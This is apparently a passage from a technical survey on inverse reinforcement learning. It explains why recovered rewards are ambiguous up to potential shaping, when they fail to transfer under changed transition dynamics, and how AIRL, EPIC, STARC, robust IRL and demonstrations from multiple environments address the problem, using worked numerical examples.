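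None of these rates applies to directions with zero curvature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the analysis of ambiguity from finite lists of states to general state spaces, such as the continuous positions and speeds of a robot. For a fixed starting distribution and fixed transition probabilities, two rewards lead to the same distribution over paths exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes in states the agent has no chance of visiting. So when the reward is a weighted sum of features, their guarantees cover only the part of the weights that the demonstrations can determine. Learning the rest requires another source of information, such as demonstrations from a second environment.

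More data can still produce a misleading answer if the algorithm ignores this limit. Suppose snow adds two hours and lucky weather brings the observed average delay down to 0.8 hours. Every policy has an expected delay of one hour, so the gradient is −0.2 at every θ. The updates keep lowering the delay weight forever, although the model's policy never changes. A larger sample would bring the gradient closer to zero but would rarely make it exactly zero.

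In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prevent this drift by removing the zero-curvature directions from both the weights and the observed counts before fitting. With deterministic transitions, this does not change the fit, because in those directions every path already has the same count as the model. On the snowy pass, it makes the gradient zero, so the delay weight stays at its starting value, which is as arbitrary as the −1 for a toll road.

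## How a recovered reward fails when transitions change at deployment

All the rewards that fit the demonstrator's policy lead to the same behaviour while the transition probabilities stay the same, so it doesn't matter which one an algorithm returns. When the probabilities change, these rewards can lead to different behaviour, and the choice can matter a great deal. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. Cao and colleagues quote Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when economic policy changes, so a model built from the old rules cannot predict the effects of a new policy. Recovering people's rewards is meant to solve this problem, but it only works if the recovered reward is the right one.

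### Where the error comes from

Suppose an algorithm observes a soft-optimal agent under transition probabilities T and returns a reward R̂ that reproduces the agent's policy exactly. R̂ can then differ from the true reward R only by potential shaping:

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where v is some function of the state. Someone now plans with R̂ in an environment with transition probabilities T′.

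1. In the new environment, the harmless shaping term for this v would be v(s) − γ Σ T′(s′|s, a) v(s′).
2. R̂ contains T where this term has T′. Adding and subtracting γ Σ T′(s′|s, a) v(s′) gives R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + [v(s) − γ Σ T′(s′|s, a) v(s′)] + γ Σ [T′(s′|s, a) − T(s′|s, a)] v(s′).
3. The first bracket cancels along paths in the new environment, so it has no effect on the policy. Planning with R̂ is therefore the same as planning with

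R(s, a) + γ Σ [T′(s′|s, a) − T(s′|s, a)] v(s′).

The second term is the error. It is zero for any action whose outcome probabilities have not changed, and zero everywhere if v is constant. Otherwise it depends on how much probability shifts between states and how much v differs between those states. The demonstrations put no limit on v, so even a small change in the transition probabilities can cause a large error.

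### Swapping two outcomes

Suppose an agent chooses once between actions a and b, with discount factor γ = 0.9. Action a leads to state X, where the reward is 1 per step, and b leads to state Y, where the reward is 0. The agent then stays in that state forever. Staying in X is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and b is worth 0.

An algorithm might instead return a reward of 9 for taking action a and nothing for anything else. The values of the two actions are the same, so the policy is too. In a new environment, the outcomes are swapped, so that a leads to Y and b to X:

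| Environment and reward | Value of a | Value of b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, true reward | 9 | 0 | a |
| Training, recovered reward | 9 | 0 | a |
| Swapped, true reward | 0 | 9 | b |
| Swapped, recovered reward | 9 | 0 | a |

Under the true reward, b is now the best choice and earns 9, but a planner using the recovered reward still picks a, which earns nothing. A soft-optimal planner using the recovered reward with τ = 1 would take b about once in 8,100 choices and earn 0.001 on average.

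The formula for the error gives the same result. Here v(X) = −10 and v is zero elsewhere. At X, the shaping adds −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, which cancels the reward of 1 per step. For action a, it adds 0.9 × 10 = 9. After the swap, the error is +9 for a and −9 for b, which exactly reverses the true preference.

A milder change in the transitions may do no harm. If each action leads to the other's outcome with probability q, the true values are 9(1 − q) for a and 9q for b, while the values under the recovered reward stay at 9 and 0. Action a is best under both rewards as long as q is below 0.5. Above 0.5, an agent that always takes the best action under the recovered reward still takes a, and gets 9(2q − 1) less than it would from b. At q = 0.6, the loss is 1.8.

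Planning with a recovered reward is sometimes no better than copying the old policy. An extreme case is Rawat and Rust's reward, ln π(a|s), where π is the old policy. With τ = 1, this reward makes every soft value zero whatever the transition probabilities are, so a soft-optimal planner returns π in every environment with the same states and actions.

### How much error to expect

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss when the change is small. They compare the shaping terms that are harmless under T with those that are harmless under T′. Each set forms a linear space, and the largest principal angle between the two spaces measures how far apart they are. This angle shrinks to zero as T′ approaches T. If the recovered reward explains the demonstrator perfectly, the loss in the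 new environment is at most

2D² sin²(angle) / η,

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards the algorithm could return and η is a constant that depends on the entropy term. Halving the sine of the angle cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound also shows why limits on the reward matter, since it becomes useless if D is unlimited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recall their earlier result that, with one demonstrator and an unrestricted reward, exact transfer is impossible even to all environments arbitrarily close to the original.

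For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Villin and colleagues show that, near the true weights, the loss is roughly proportional to the squared error in the weights, with the error in each direction multiplied by the curvature there in the new environment. An error in a direction with no curvature therefore causes no loss. In the toll–bridge example, a wrong toll weight causes no loss as long as every toll road has a bridge.

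### Rewards that depend only on the state

A reward that depended only on the state would still have worked after the swap. To reproduce the training policy, such a reward must be exactly 1 higher per step in X than in Y, because that difference gives the action leading to X an advantage of 9 when the agent chooses. After the swap, b leads to X, so the planner picks b.

This works because the restriction rules out the v that caused the failure. If transitions are deterministic and all states are linked through common predecessors, v must be constant and the error is zero. In the example, X and Y are linked, but no transition leads to the starting state, so its reward remains undetermined. That is harmless after the swap, but if a new environment let the agent return to the start, a planner might keep it there forever to collect a reward the algorithm had set arbitrarily.

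Restricting the reward to states is wrong if the agent cares about the action itself. Suppose a is a coastal road that a driver takes for the view, and the driver doesn't care which of the two destinations they reach. Then the true reward is 9 for taking a. A state-only algorithm would attribute the driver's choice to destination X, and after the swap it would send the driver along b. The demonstrations are the same whether the driver cares about the road or the destination, so only prior knowledge about the driver can justify the restriction.

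A modeller could add the last action to the state, so that a function of the state can represent a liking for the coastal road. But this brings the ambiguity back, because in training the driver reaches X only by a and Y only by b.

### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the state-only restriction into a method for large tasks with unknown transition probabilities. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. The discriminator's estimate that a step came from the demonstrator has the form

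D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g and h are neural networks. The first represents the reward and the second the shaping. Training repeats three steps:

1. The current policy π acts in the environment and produces a batch of paths.
2. The discriminator adjusts g and h to separate these paths from the demonstrations.
3. The policy improves on the reward ln D − ln(1 − D). This equals f − ln π(a|s), so the policy maximises f plus causal entropy, as in causal-entropy IRL.

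If training succeeds, the policy matches the demonstrator's, the discriminator's best output is D = 1/2, and f equals ln π(a|s). If f were a single unrestricted function of the state and action, the method would therefore return the reward that can only copy the old policy. Splitting f allows h to represent the shaping separately from g. Fu and colleagues show that when transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers this reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant. The user then keeps g as the reward and discards h.

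The main theorem in "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Fu et al., 2018) assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the training transitions satisfy a "decomposability condition", which means that all states are linked. Under these assumptions, any state-only reward that reproduces the policy in training also gives the right policy under all other transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues showed that the decomposability condition is not enough when transitions are random.

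A second theorem states the converse, that a reward which gives the right policy under all transition probabilities must depend only on the state. This is too strong as stated, because adding Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping term to a state-only reward makes it depend on the next state without changing the policy under any transition probabilities. The theorem does hold for rewards that depend only on the state and action. If all actions in a state had the same outcomes, any difference between their rewards would change the policy, although the true reward would give no reason to prefer any of them.

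### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one state and 0 elsewhere. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, the method recovered the true reward, which still led to optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. Letting the reward also depend on the action produced a shaped reward, which led to behaviour only slightly better than random after the change.

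The next experiments used two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by going around a wall, on the left in training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and its two front legs were shrunk and disabled for the test. In each task, the algorithm learned a reward in the original environment, and a new policy was then trained on that reward in the altered one.

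Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently in the altered maze. Rewards that could depend on the action encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked. The disabled ant, trained on the state-only reward, learned a new way to move, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, averaged over five runs, less than half the 315.5 scored by an ant trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the demonstrations by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which does not recover a reward, scored −58.8.

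Other researchers later ran the same comparison. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports maze scores of −8.07 for state-only AIRL and −19.28 for the version with actions, where higher is better. The ant scores were 175.5 and 46.1. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports state-only scores of −8.87 on the maze and 111.7 on the ant. Its own variant, which lets the weight on entropy vary between states, scored 298.1 on the ant. In these results, removing the action from the reward helps in both tasks, but the ant's score varies considerably between implementations.

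Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance when the environment does not change. In a simulation of a running "half-cheetah", Fu and colleagues found that the policy trained alongside the reward scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with one that could depend on the action. One possible reason is that the true reward in such tasks often includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action. The restriction reduced scores much less on three other benchmarks.

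### Later criticism of the transfer results

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, repeated the maze test and also trained new policies on the learned rewards in the original maze. The table shows average scores under the true reward, where scores closer to zero are better. Scores for the new policies are averaged over nine runs.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original maze | New policy, altered maze |
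|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from comparisons of paths | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL rewards failed in the altered maze, but they had already failed in the original one, so the change of wall cannot be the main cause. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps taken by the policy trained alongside them, but not for the different steps a new policy tries while learning. AIRL's theorems do not cover this problem, because they assume a reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly.

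Success in one environment is also weak evidence that a reward is right. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but C above B. An agent following the learned reward goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. Gleave and Toyer similarly warn that rewards consistent with the demonstrations may lead to different behaviour only in states the demonstrator never visited.

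Gleave and colleagues propose a distance between rewards, called EPIC, to find such errors before deployment. EPIC removes potential shaping from both rewards and then measures how strongly they correlate over a chosen set of transitions. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance to the true reward guarantees a small loss even under new transition probabilities, if the chosen set covers the transitions that optimal policies make under those probabilities.

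In one small grid example, two rewards lead to the same best policy when every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. When moves can slip, the best policy for one of them incurs a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. EPIC is mainly useful for benchmarks, because a modeller who has only demonstrations lacks the true reward, or a good substitute, to compare the recovered reward with.

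Later papers also reported poor transfer. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a variant of AIRL that reuses old experience failed to retrain the altered ant but succeeded in the maze, though with high variance. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) lists several such reports and notes that critics blame the decomposability condition or gaps in the proof that AIRL recovers the reward.

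Zhang and colleagues defend the framework and blame the reinforcement learning algorithms used with it. They replace the decomposability condition with a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy. They argue that if P − I, where I is the identity matrix, has rank one less than the number of states, a state-only reward transfers to all transition probabilities as γ approaches 1. They also show that large random matrices almost always meet this condition.

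However, the robot on the chequered floor shows that the condition is too weak. If the floor has one white and one black tile, P − I has rank 1, as the condition requires for two states, yet the robot's behaviour still fits any preference between the colours. If a new environment let the robot stay on a tile, a reward that favours white and one that favours black would lead to opposite behaviour. The random matrices are also a poor model of a maze, because they usually allow a jump from any state to any other in one step.

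They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh experience from the current policy, then training the new policy with one that reuses old experience. This advice may still be sound, and they report that the combination transfers significantly better. The failures in the original maze would also be consistent with unstable training.

The problem remains open in 2026. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) still describes reward transfer as unreliable for new combinations of transition probabilities and goals. Its method learns a separate representation of each and transfers better than earlier methods on simulated control tasks. However, it uses limited supervision from the target environment, so it does not show that demonstrations from the original environment are enough.

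### A missing charging tile

A recovered reward can also fail for reasons other than potential shaping. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, describe a robot on a grid that has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. In the full task, a wet robot must also dry off before it recharges. They applied MaxEnt IRL with three yes-or-no features: whether the robot is on lava, whether it is on a charging tile, and whether it is wet. With a discount factor of γ = 0.69, the best path under the learned reward avoided the lava and reached a charger. When they removed one charging tile and kept the same reward and discount factor, the best path crossed lava, although a safe route to another charger existed.

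A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a charger, which ends the task, and −0.3 for each lava tile it crosses. One charger is four steps away. Another is five steps away by a route that crosses lava on the third step, or ten steps away by a safe route.

| Route | Value at γ = 0.69 | Value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Near charger | 0.23 | 0.81 |
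| Far charger, across lava | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Far charger, safe route | 0.02 | 0.60 |

With both chargers in place, the robot goes to the near one at either discount factor. Without the near charger, it crosses the lava at γ = 0.69 but not at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.69, discounting over ten steps reduces the value of the remaining charger so much that the shortcut is worth the penalty.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that other discount factors would avoid the lava in their example too, but object that searching for one by hand defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. A larger lava penalty would also work, and in the invented example any penalty above about 0.4 is enough at γ = 0.69. But if no demonstration touches lava, the size of the penalty comes from the modeller's settings rather than from the demonstrator.

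The lava grid is therefore a constructed example and isn't evidence of how often such failures occur, but it shows that a state-only reward isn't enough for safe transfer. The learned reward depended only on the robot's state, and the failure came from a trade-off between lava and delay that never arose in the original layout.

### When the same penalty stops working

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, note that slightly different transition probabilities can also change the task that a fixed reward encodes. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, show how this can happen even when a designer chooses the reward. Their agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state, such as a collision with a wall. It has two actions:

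- **a₁** always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal.
- **a₂** leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the agent slips into a bad state and stays there for ever.

The agent should take a₂ whenever p is below 1, because a₁ never succeeds. Suppose the goal pays 1, each step in a bad state costs r, and γ = 0.8. Then a₁ is worth 0.64 − 0.8r, and a₂ is worth 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr, since staying in the bad state for ever costs 0.8r/(1 − 0.8) = 4r. The agent prefers a₂ when

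r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 keeps the agent from entering the bad state on purpose. At p = 0.15, the penalty must exceed 0.48, so a penalty of 0.3 chosen at p = 0.1 would no longer be enough. At p = 0.2 or higher, no penalty works. At p = 0.3, for example, the expected discounted time in bad states is 1.2 steps for a₂ and 0.8 for a₁, so raising the penalty makes a₂ even less attractive.

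The same problem affects a reward recovered from demonstrations. Any penalty above 0.16 is consistent with a demonstrator who always takes a₂ at p = 0.1, but none of these penalties gives the intended behaviour at p = 0.3. Better estimation cannot fix this, because the demonstrator aims to avoid bad states altogether, while the reward measures the expected time spent in them.

The claim that no reward can work depends on applying the penalty at every step. If the penalty r applied only on entering a bad state, the agent would prefer a₂ when r > 0.8p/(1 − p), so for every p below 1 some penalty would work. That threshold would still rise from 0.09 at p = 0.1 to 0.34 at p = 0.3 and 7.2 at p = 0.9, so the right penalty would still depend on the environment.

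Littman and colleagues think rewards work best when every outcome has a value in a common unit, such as time, money or energy. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi weights, which they expressed in seconds, come close to this, but scuffing a wall is much harder to value in such a unit.

As an alternative, Littman and colleagues propose specifying the task in a form of temporal logic, a language for rules about what must happen and in what order. The rule here is to avoid bad states until the agent reaches the goal, within a random time limit. To apply it, the planner remembers whether the agent has already entered a bad state and counts the whole attempt as a failure if it has. Maximising the chance of success then selects a₂ for every p below 1. (The paper's text names a₁ at this point, which must be a slip, since a₁ always breaks the rule.)

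## When the demonstrator's dynamics differ from the learner's

A recovered reward can also be wrong before any deployment if the learner fits it with transition probabilities that differ from the demonstrator's. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, give the example of an autonomous car that learns from an expert driving a car with different technical characteristics. The demonstrations record where the expert's car went, including any skids onto the verge. The learner looks for weights that would make its own car visit the same places equally often. If its own car never skids, those weights must make it drive onto the verge deliberately.

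Their learner uses causal-entropy IRL with one feature per state, so matching feature counts means matching the discounted share of time the expert spends in each state. The learner has access to its own transition probabilities but not the expert's. They don't match actions, because the action that reaches a place in one car may not reach it in another. Matching the frequency of each state-action pair would require the learner to copy the expert's policy, which generally leads to different states in a different car.

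### A failure copied as a choice

In a worked example from the paper, an agent makes a single choice. Action a₁ is meant to lead to a good state, which pays 1 per step for ever. Action a₂ always leads to a bad state, which pays −1 per step for ever. In the expert's environment, a₁ sometimes fails and leads to the bad state. In the learner's, it never fails. With γ = 0.9 and a failure rate of 5%, the learner goes wrong as follows:

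1. Reaching the good state is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and reaching the bad state is worth −9.
2. The expert always takes a₁ and reaches the good state in 95% of runs. It earns 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 9 = 8.1, the most its environment allows.
3. To reach the good state in only 95% of runs, the learner has to take a₂ in the other 5%.
4. The learner therefore also earns 8.1, although it could earn 9 by always taking a₁.

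The recovered weights can produce a better policy than this one. A soft-optimal agent takes a₁ with odds of 19 to 1 if a₁ is worth ln 19 ≈ 2.94 more than a₂, so the good state's weight is 2.94/9 ≈ 0.33 above the bad state's. This difference is smaller than the true difference of 2, but it has the right sign, and a planner that always takes the best action under these weights would earn the full 9.

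Planning this way no longer helps once the expert fails more often than it succeeds. If a₁ failed 60% of the time, the expert would still always take it, since a₂ never reaches the good state. The learner would match the recorded outcomes by taking a₂ in 60% of runs, and the fitted weight would be higher for the bad state. A planner using those weights would take a₂ every time and earn −9.

### When no policy can match

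Sometimes no policy lets the learner match the expert's state visit frequencies. Viano and colleagues test for this with a set of linear equations. For each state, the expert's visit frequency must equal the share of runs that start there plus the discounted flow into that state, calculated with the learner's transition probabilities. The unknowns are the learner's action probabilities, which must also add up to one in each state. According to their theorem, a matching policy exists exactly when these equations have a solution, which they check by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

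The test is necessary but not sufficient, because it allows negative probabilities. Suppose the roles in the example are reversed, so that a₁ never fails for the expert but fails 5% of the time for the learner. The expert always reaches the good state, but the learner can reach it in at most 95% of runs, so no policy can match the expert. The test still passes because the equations have a solution, with a probability of 1.053 for a₁ and −0.053 for a₂.

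The impossible target does no harm in this example. The learner always visits the good state less often than the expert does, so each update raises that state's weight, and the policy approaches always taking a₁, which is optimal. In general, though, the weights grow in a direction that separates the expert's visits from those the learner can achieve, and that direction may not match the true reward.

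Other methods discard demonstrations the learner cannot reproduce. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, describes robots that cannot make some human movements because of torque limits or friction. In one method it covers, by Cao and Sadigh, a model outputs the action that would produce each observed transition, or "None" if no action would, and the robot learns only from the demonstrations it can reproduce. The survey notes that such a model can be hard to learn accurately. Filtering would not have helped in the original example, because the learner can reproduce all of the expert's paths, including the unlucky ones. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the learner cannot represent the expert's policy.

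### How large the loss can be

To measure the mismatch, take each state and action in turn and add up the absolute differences between the two environments' next-state probabilities. The largest of these sums is d. In the example, a₁ gives |1 − 0.95| + |0 − 0.05| = 0.1, and a₂ gives 0, so d = 0.1. Viano and colleagues prove that the learner loses at most

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² × d,

compared with a learner whose demonstrations come from its own environment. Here |R|max is the largest absolute reward in any state. The argument assumes an optimal expert and a match that the learner can achieve:

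1. The reward depends only on the state, so by the matching guarantee the learner earns exactly what the expert earned.
2. The loss is therefore the difference between the best achievable totals in the two environments.
3. A mismatch of d changes the expected value of the next state by at most d times |R|max/(1 − γ), the largest possible value of a state. This change is discounted by γ and can recur at every step, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

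For a soft-optimal expert, their bound has an additional term proportional to √d, which shrinks more slowly as the environments become more alike.

In the example, the bound is 0.9 × 1/0.01 × 0.1 = 9, ten times the actual loss of 0.9. Viano and colleagues nevertheless cite this example as evidence that the bound is tight. The exact loss, γd/(1 − γ), is proportional to d, so no bound could shrink faster than d. But the example does not show that the second factor of 1/(1 − γ) is necessary, because a₁ can fail only once.

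A small change to the example shows that it is. Let the agent start in the good state and choose at every step between staying and leaving for the bad state. In the expert's environment, an attempt to stay fails with probability d/2. The learner's attempts never fail, so it matches the expert by leaving on purpose at that rate. It then loses γd / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γd/2)).

| Mismatch d | Bound | Loss with one choice | Loss with a choice at every step |
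|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

As d shrinks, the loss in the last column approaches the bound, so the bound cannot be improved in general for small mismatches.

Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment needs to be. For long tasks, it needs to be very accurate. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 9,900 × d. A perfect run earns 100, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires d to be no more than about 0.0001, which would be very hard to verify for a real car.

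### Training against an opponent

A modeller who knew the expert's transition probabilities could use them to fit the weights, then plan with the learner's own. The remaining risk would be that the environment changes only after learning, as in the previous section. Viano and colleagues assume that the expert's probabilities are unknown and instead deliberately make the learner's training environment worse.

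At each step of training, the learner's policy chooses the action with probability α. With probability 1 − α, an opponent takes over and chooses the action that is worst for the learner. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute how often the mixture of learner and opponent visits each state.
2. Adjust the weights to bring these visits closer to the expert's.
3. Solve the game between the two players for the new weights. The learner follows a soft-optimal policy that expects the worst from the opponent.

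After training, the learner acts alone. In the original example with α = 0.95, the opponent takes a₂ whenever it has control, which accounts for all of the expert's visits to the bad state. The mixture matches the expert only if the learner always takes a₁, so the learner earns 9 and the loss disappears. With a weaker opponent, α = 0.98, the learner still takes a₂ about 3% of the time and earns 8.45.

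The example suits the method unusually well because the opponent interferes exactly as often as the expert's action failed, and with the same result. The opponent can choose only among the learner's own actions, so it cannot imitate a failure that none of those actions would produce. When an exact match is possible, the general guarantee is weaker than the one for ordinary causal-entropy IRL. At α = 0.95 it allows a loss of up to 19 in the example, where the best and worst policies differ by only 18, so support for the method comes mainly from experiments.

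### Tests on noisy grids

Viano and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and an "objectworld", a grid where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. The noise level was the probability that a move sent the agent to a random cell. It ranged from 0 to 0.2 for the expert and from 0 to 0.1 for the learner. They scored each learned policy by the true reward in the learner's environment.

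Ordinary causal-entropy IRL did worse as the expert's noise rose above the learner's, while the robust version performed close to a planner that knew the true reward. When the expert's noise was low, the robust version sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one because it guarded against interference that did not occur. The robust version also did much better on a gridworld with only three features (two kinds of danger and a constant penalty per step), which is closer to the usual setting for reward weights.

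The main comparison gives the robust method an advantage because it shows the best result from four values of α, from 0.8 to 0.95. A user without the true reward could not choose α that way. Viano and colleagues recommend setting 1 − α to about half the estimated mismatch d, and they separately tested the effect of a wrong estimate. With the learner's noise at 0.05, an opponent with 5% control protected the learner until the expert's noise reached about 0.10, and one with 10% control did so until about 0.15. Beyond those points, performance fell roughly in proportion to the remaining mismatch. At noise levels where 5% control was enough, 10% control gave worse results.

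The direction of the mismatch also mattered. When the expert's environment was less noisy than the learner's, both versions generally did well, as in the example with the roles reversed. All these tests scored the policy learned in training. None tested whether the recovered weights could be used to plan in a third environment.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

The inferred reward can be far from the true one even if the learner's model is only slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when an algorithm with a wrong model of the demonstrator still infers a reward that ranks all policies in the right order. That criterion treats small and large errors alike, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between rewards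 called STARC. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. They prove that any error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, even if the algorithm observes the expert's exact policy.

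The proof for transition probabilities uses rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability in the expert's environment, but the learner's model puts the probability of X at 51%. One reward is zero for both outcomes, and another is 100 for X and −100 for Y. The expert behaves the same way under both rewards because both average zero. Under the learner's model, the second reward gives the action an expected reward of 2. If an alternative action gives 1 for certain, the alternative is better under the first reward and the original action is better under the second.

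The threshold is 0.5 because such pairs of rewards can rank policies in almost opposite orders. The distance between them is then close to 1, so any single estimate must be at least about 0.5 away from one of them.

An error in the discount factor matters because potential shaping that cancels out under one discount factor doesn't cancel out under another. Suppose a route has two legs, and we add 90 to the reward for the first and subtract 100 from the reward for the second. An agent with γ = 0.9 is indifferent to the change, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. In a model with γ = 0.91, the change lowers the route's value by 1, and scaling up both amounts can make this difference arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so a modeller is unlikely to get γ exactly right.

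These theorems are compatible with the bound of Viano and colleagues, which shrinks to zero as the mismatch does, because the two results measure error differently. Viano and colleagues fix the largest reward and measure the loss in units of reward. In the X–Y example, the largest reward is 100 and the wrong choice loses only 1. STARC does not depend on the overall scale of the reward, so a reversed ranking can count as a complete failure however small the loss.

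The theorems also describe the worst case over all possible rewards, so a single bad pair of rewards can rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards could help, provided the true reward stays in the restricted set. Using a few features shared across many states restricts the rewards in this way, because a weight that produces a large payoff in one place has to fit the expert's choices everywhere else. Some evidence suggests that typical errors are less extreme. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them.

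A wrong temperature does less damage, because it only rescales the inferred reward. Villin and colleagues show that, for a soft-optimal planner, the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch. They also show that if the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal, but the behaviour is soft-optimal for a reward close to the true one, the recovered reward transfers as well as the demonstrator's own, apart from the usual error from limited data. This result covers mistaken goals and unexpected randomness, but it requires the learner to know the transition probabilities under which the demonstrator acted.

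## Demonstrations from several environments

A change in transition probabilities can make a recovered reward fail, but it can also reveal the right reward if the demonstrator acts under it first. Suppose an observer watches the agent in the two-action example both before and after the outcomes of a and b are swapped. Let r be the extra reward for taking a instead of b, and let d be how much more X pays per step than Y. With τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the log-odds of choosing a give two equations:

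- before the swap, r + 9d = 9
- after the swap, r − 9d = −9.

Adding the two equations gives r = 0, and subtracting them gives d = 1. The actions therefore carry no immediate reward, and X is worth 1 more per step than Y. A driver who takes action a for the view would choose it in both environments. The second equation would then be r − 9d = 9, giving r = 9 and d = 0. A single environment shows only the sum of immediate reward and future value. The swap reverses the sign of the future value term but doesn't change the immediate reward, so demonstrations from both environments separate the two.

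### Solving for two value functions

Cao and colleagues extend this argument to any two environments with the same states and actions. The policies are π₁ and π₂, and E₁ and E₂ are averages over next states in each environment.

1. Each policy determines the reward up to one unknown value function, so R(s, a) = τ ln π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)], and the same holds with 2 in place of 1.
2. The demonstrator has the same reward in both environments, so the two expressions are equal. Rearranging gives v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] = τ ln π₂(a|s) − τ ln π₁(a|s).
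3. The right-hand side is known. With n states and k actions, this is a system of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns.
4. Solving for v₁ and substituting it into the first expression gives the reward.

The system has a solution that is unique up to a constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] for all states and actions

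only when v₁ or v₂ is constant. In other words, apart from constants, no shaping term is invisible in both environments. Cao and colleagues' second theorem states that, under this condition, either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to an added constant.

The first possibility is a useful warning. Ten states and five actions give 50 equations for 20 unknowns, so a demonstrator whose reward changed between environments will usually produce a contradiction. The two-action example has no more equations than unknowns, so a change in reward can go undetected. An agent that liked a for its own sake before the swap and b afterwards would make the same choices as one that cares about X, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it cares about X.

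### A test that needs no demonstrations

The condition involves only transition probabilities and discount factors, so a modeller can check it before collecting demonstrations. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) express it as a matrix rank test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For n states, their matrix has one row for each state-action pair and 2n columns. The first n columns generate every shaping term that leaves behaviour in the first environment unchanged, and the other n do the same for the second. Adding a constant to the reward changes behaviour in neither environment, so at most 2n − 1 columns can be linearly independent. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1.

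In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. A pair that differed much less also passed the test. Both environments used the same grid of 100 cells, but the demonstrator's moves went to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time in one and 20% of the time in the other. Rolland and colleagues recovered the true reward up to a constant from the two policies.

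The two-action example fails the test. The rank is 4 instead of 5 because the starting state's reward remains undetermined even with both environments.

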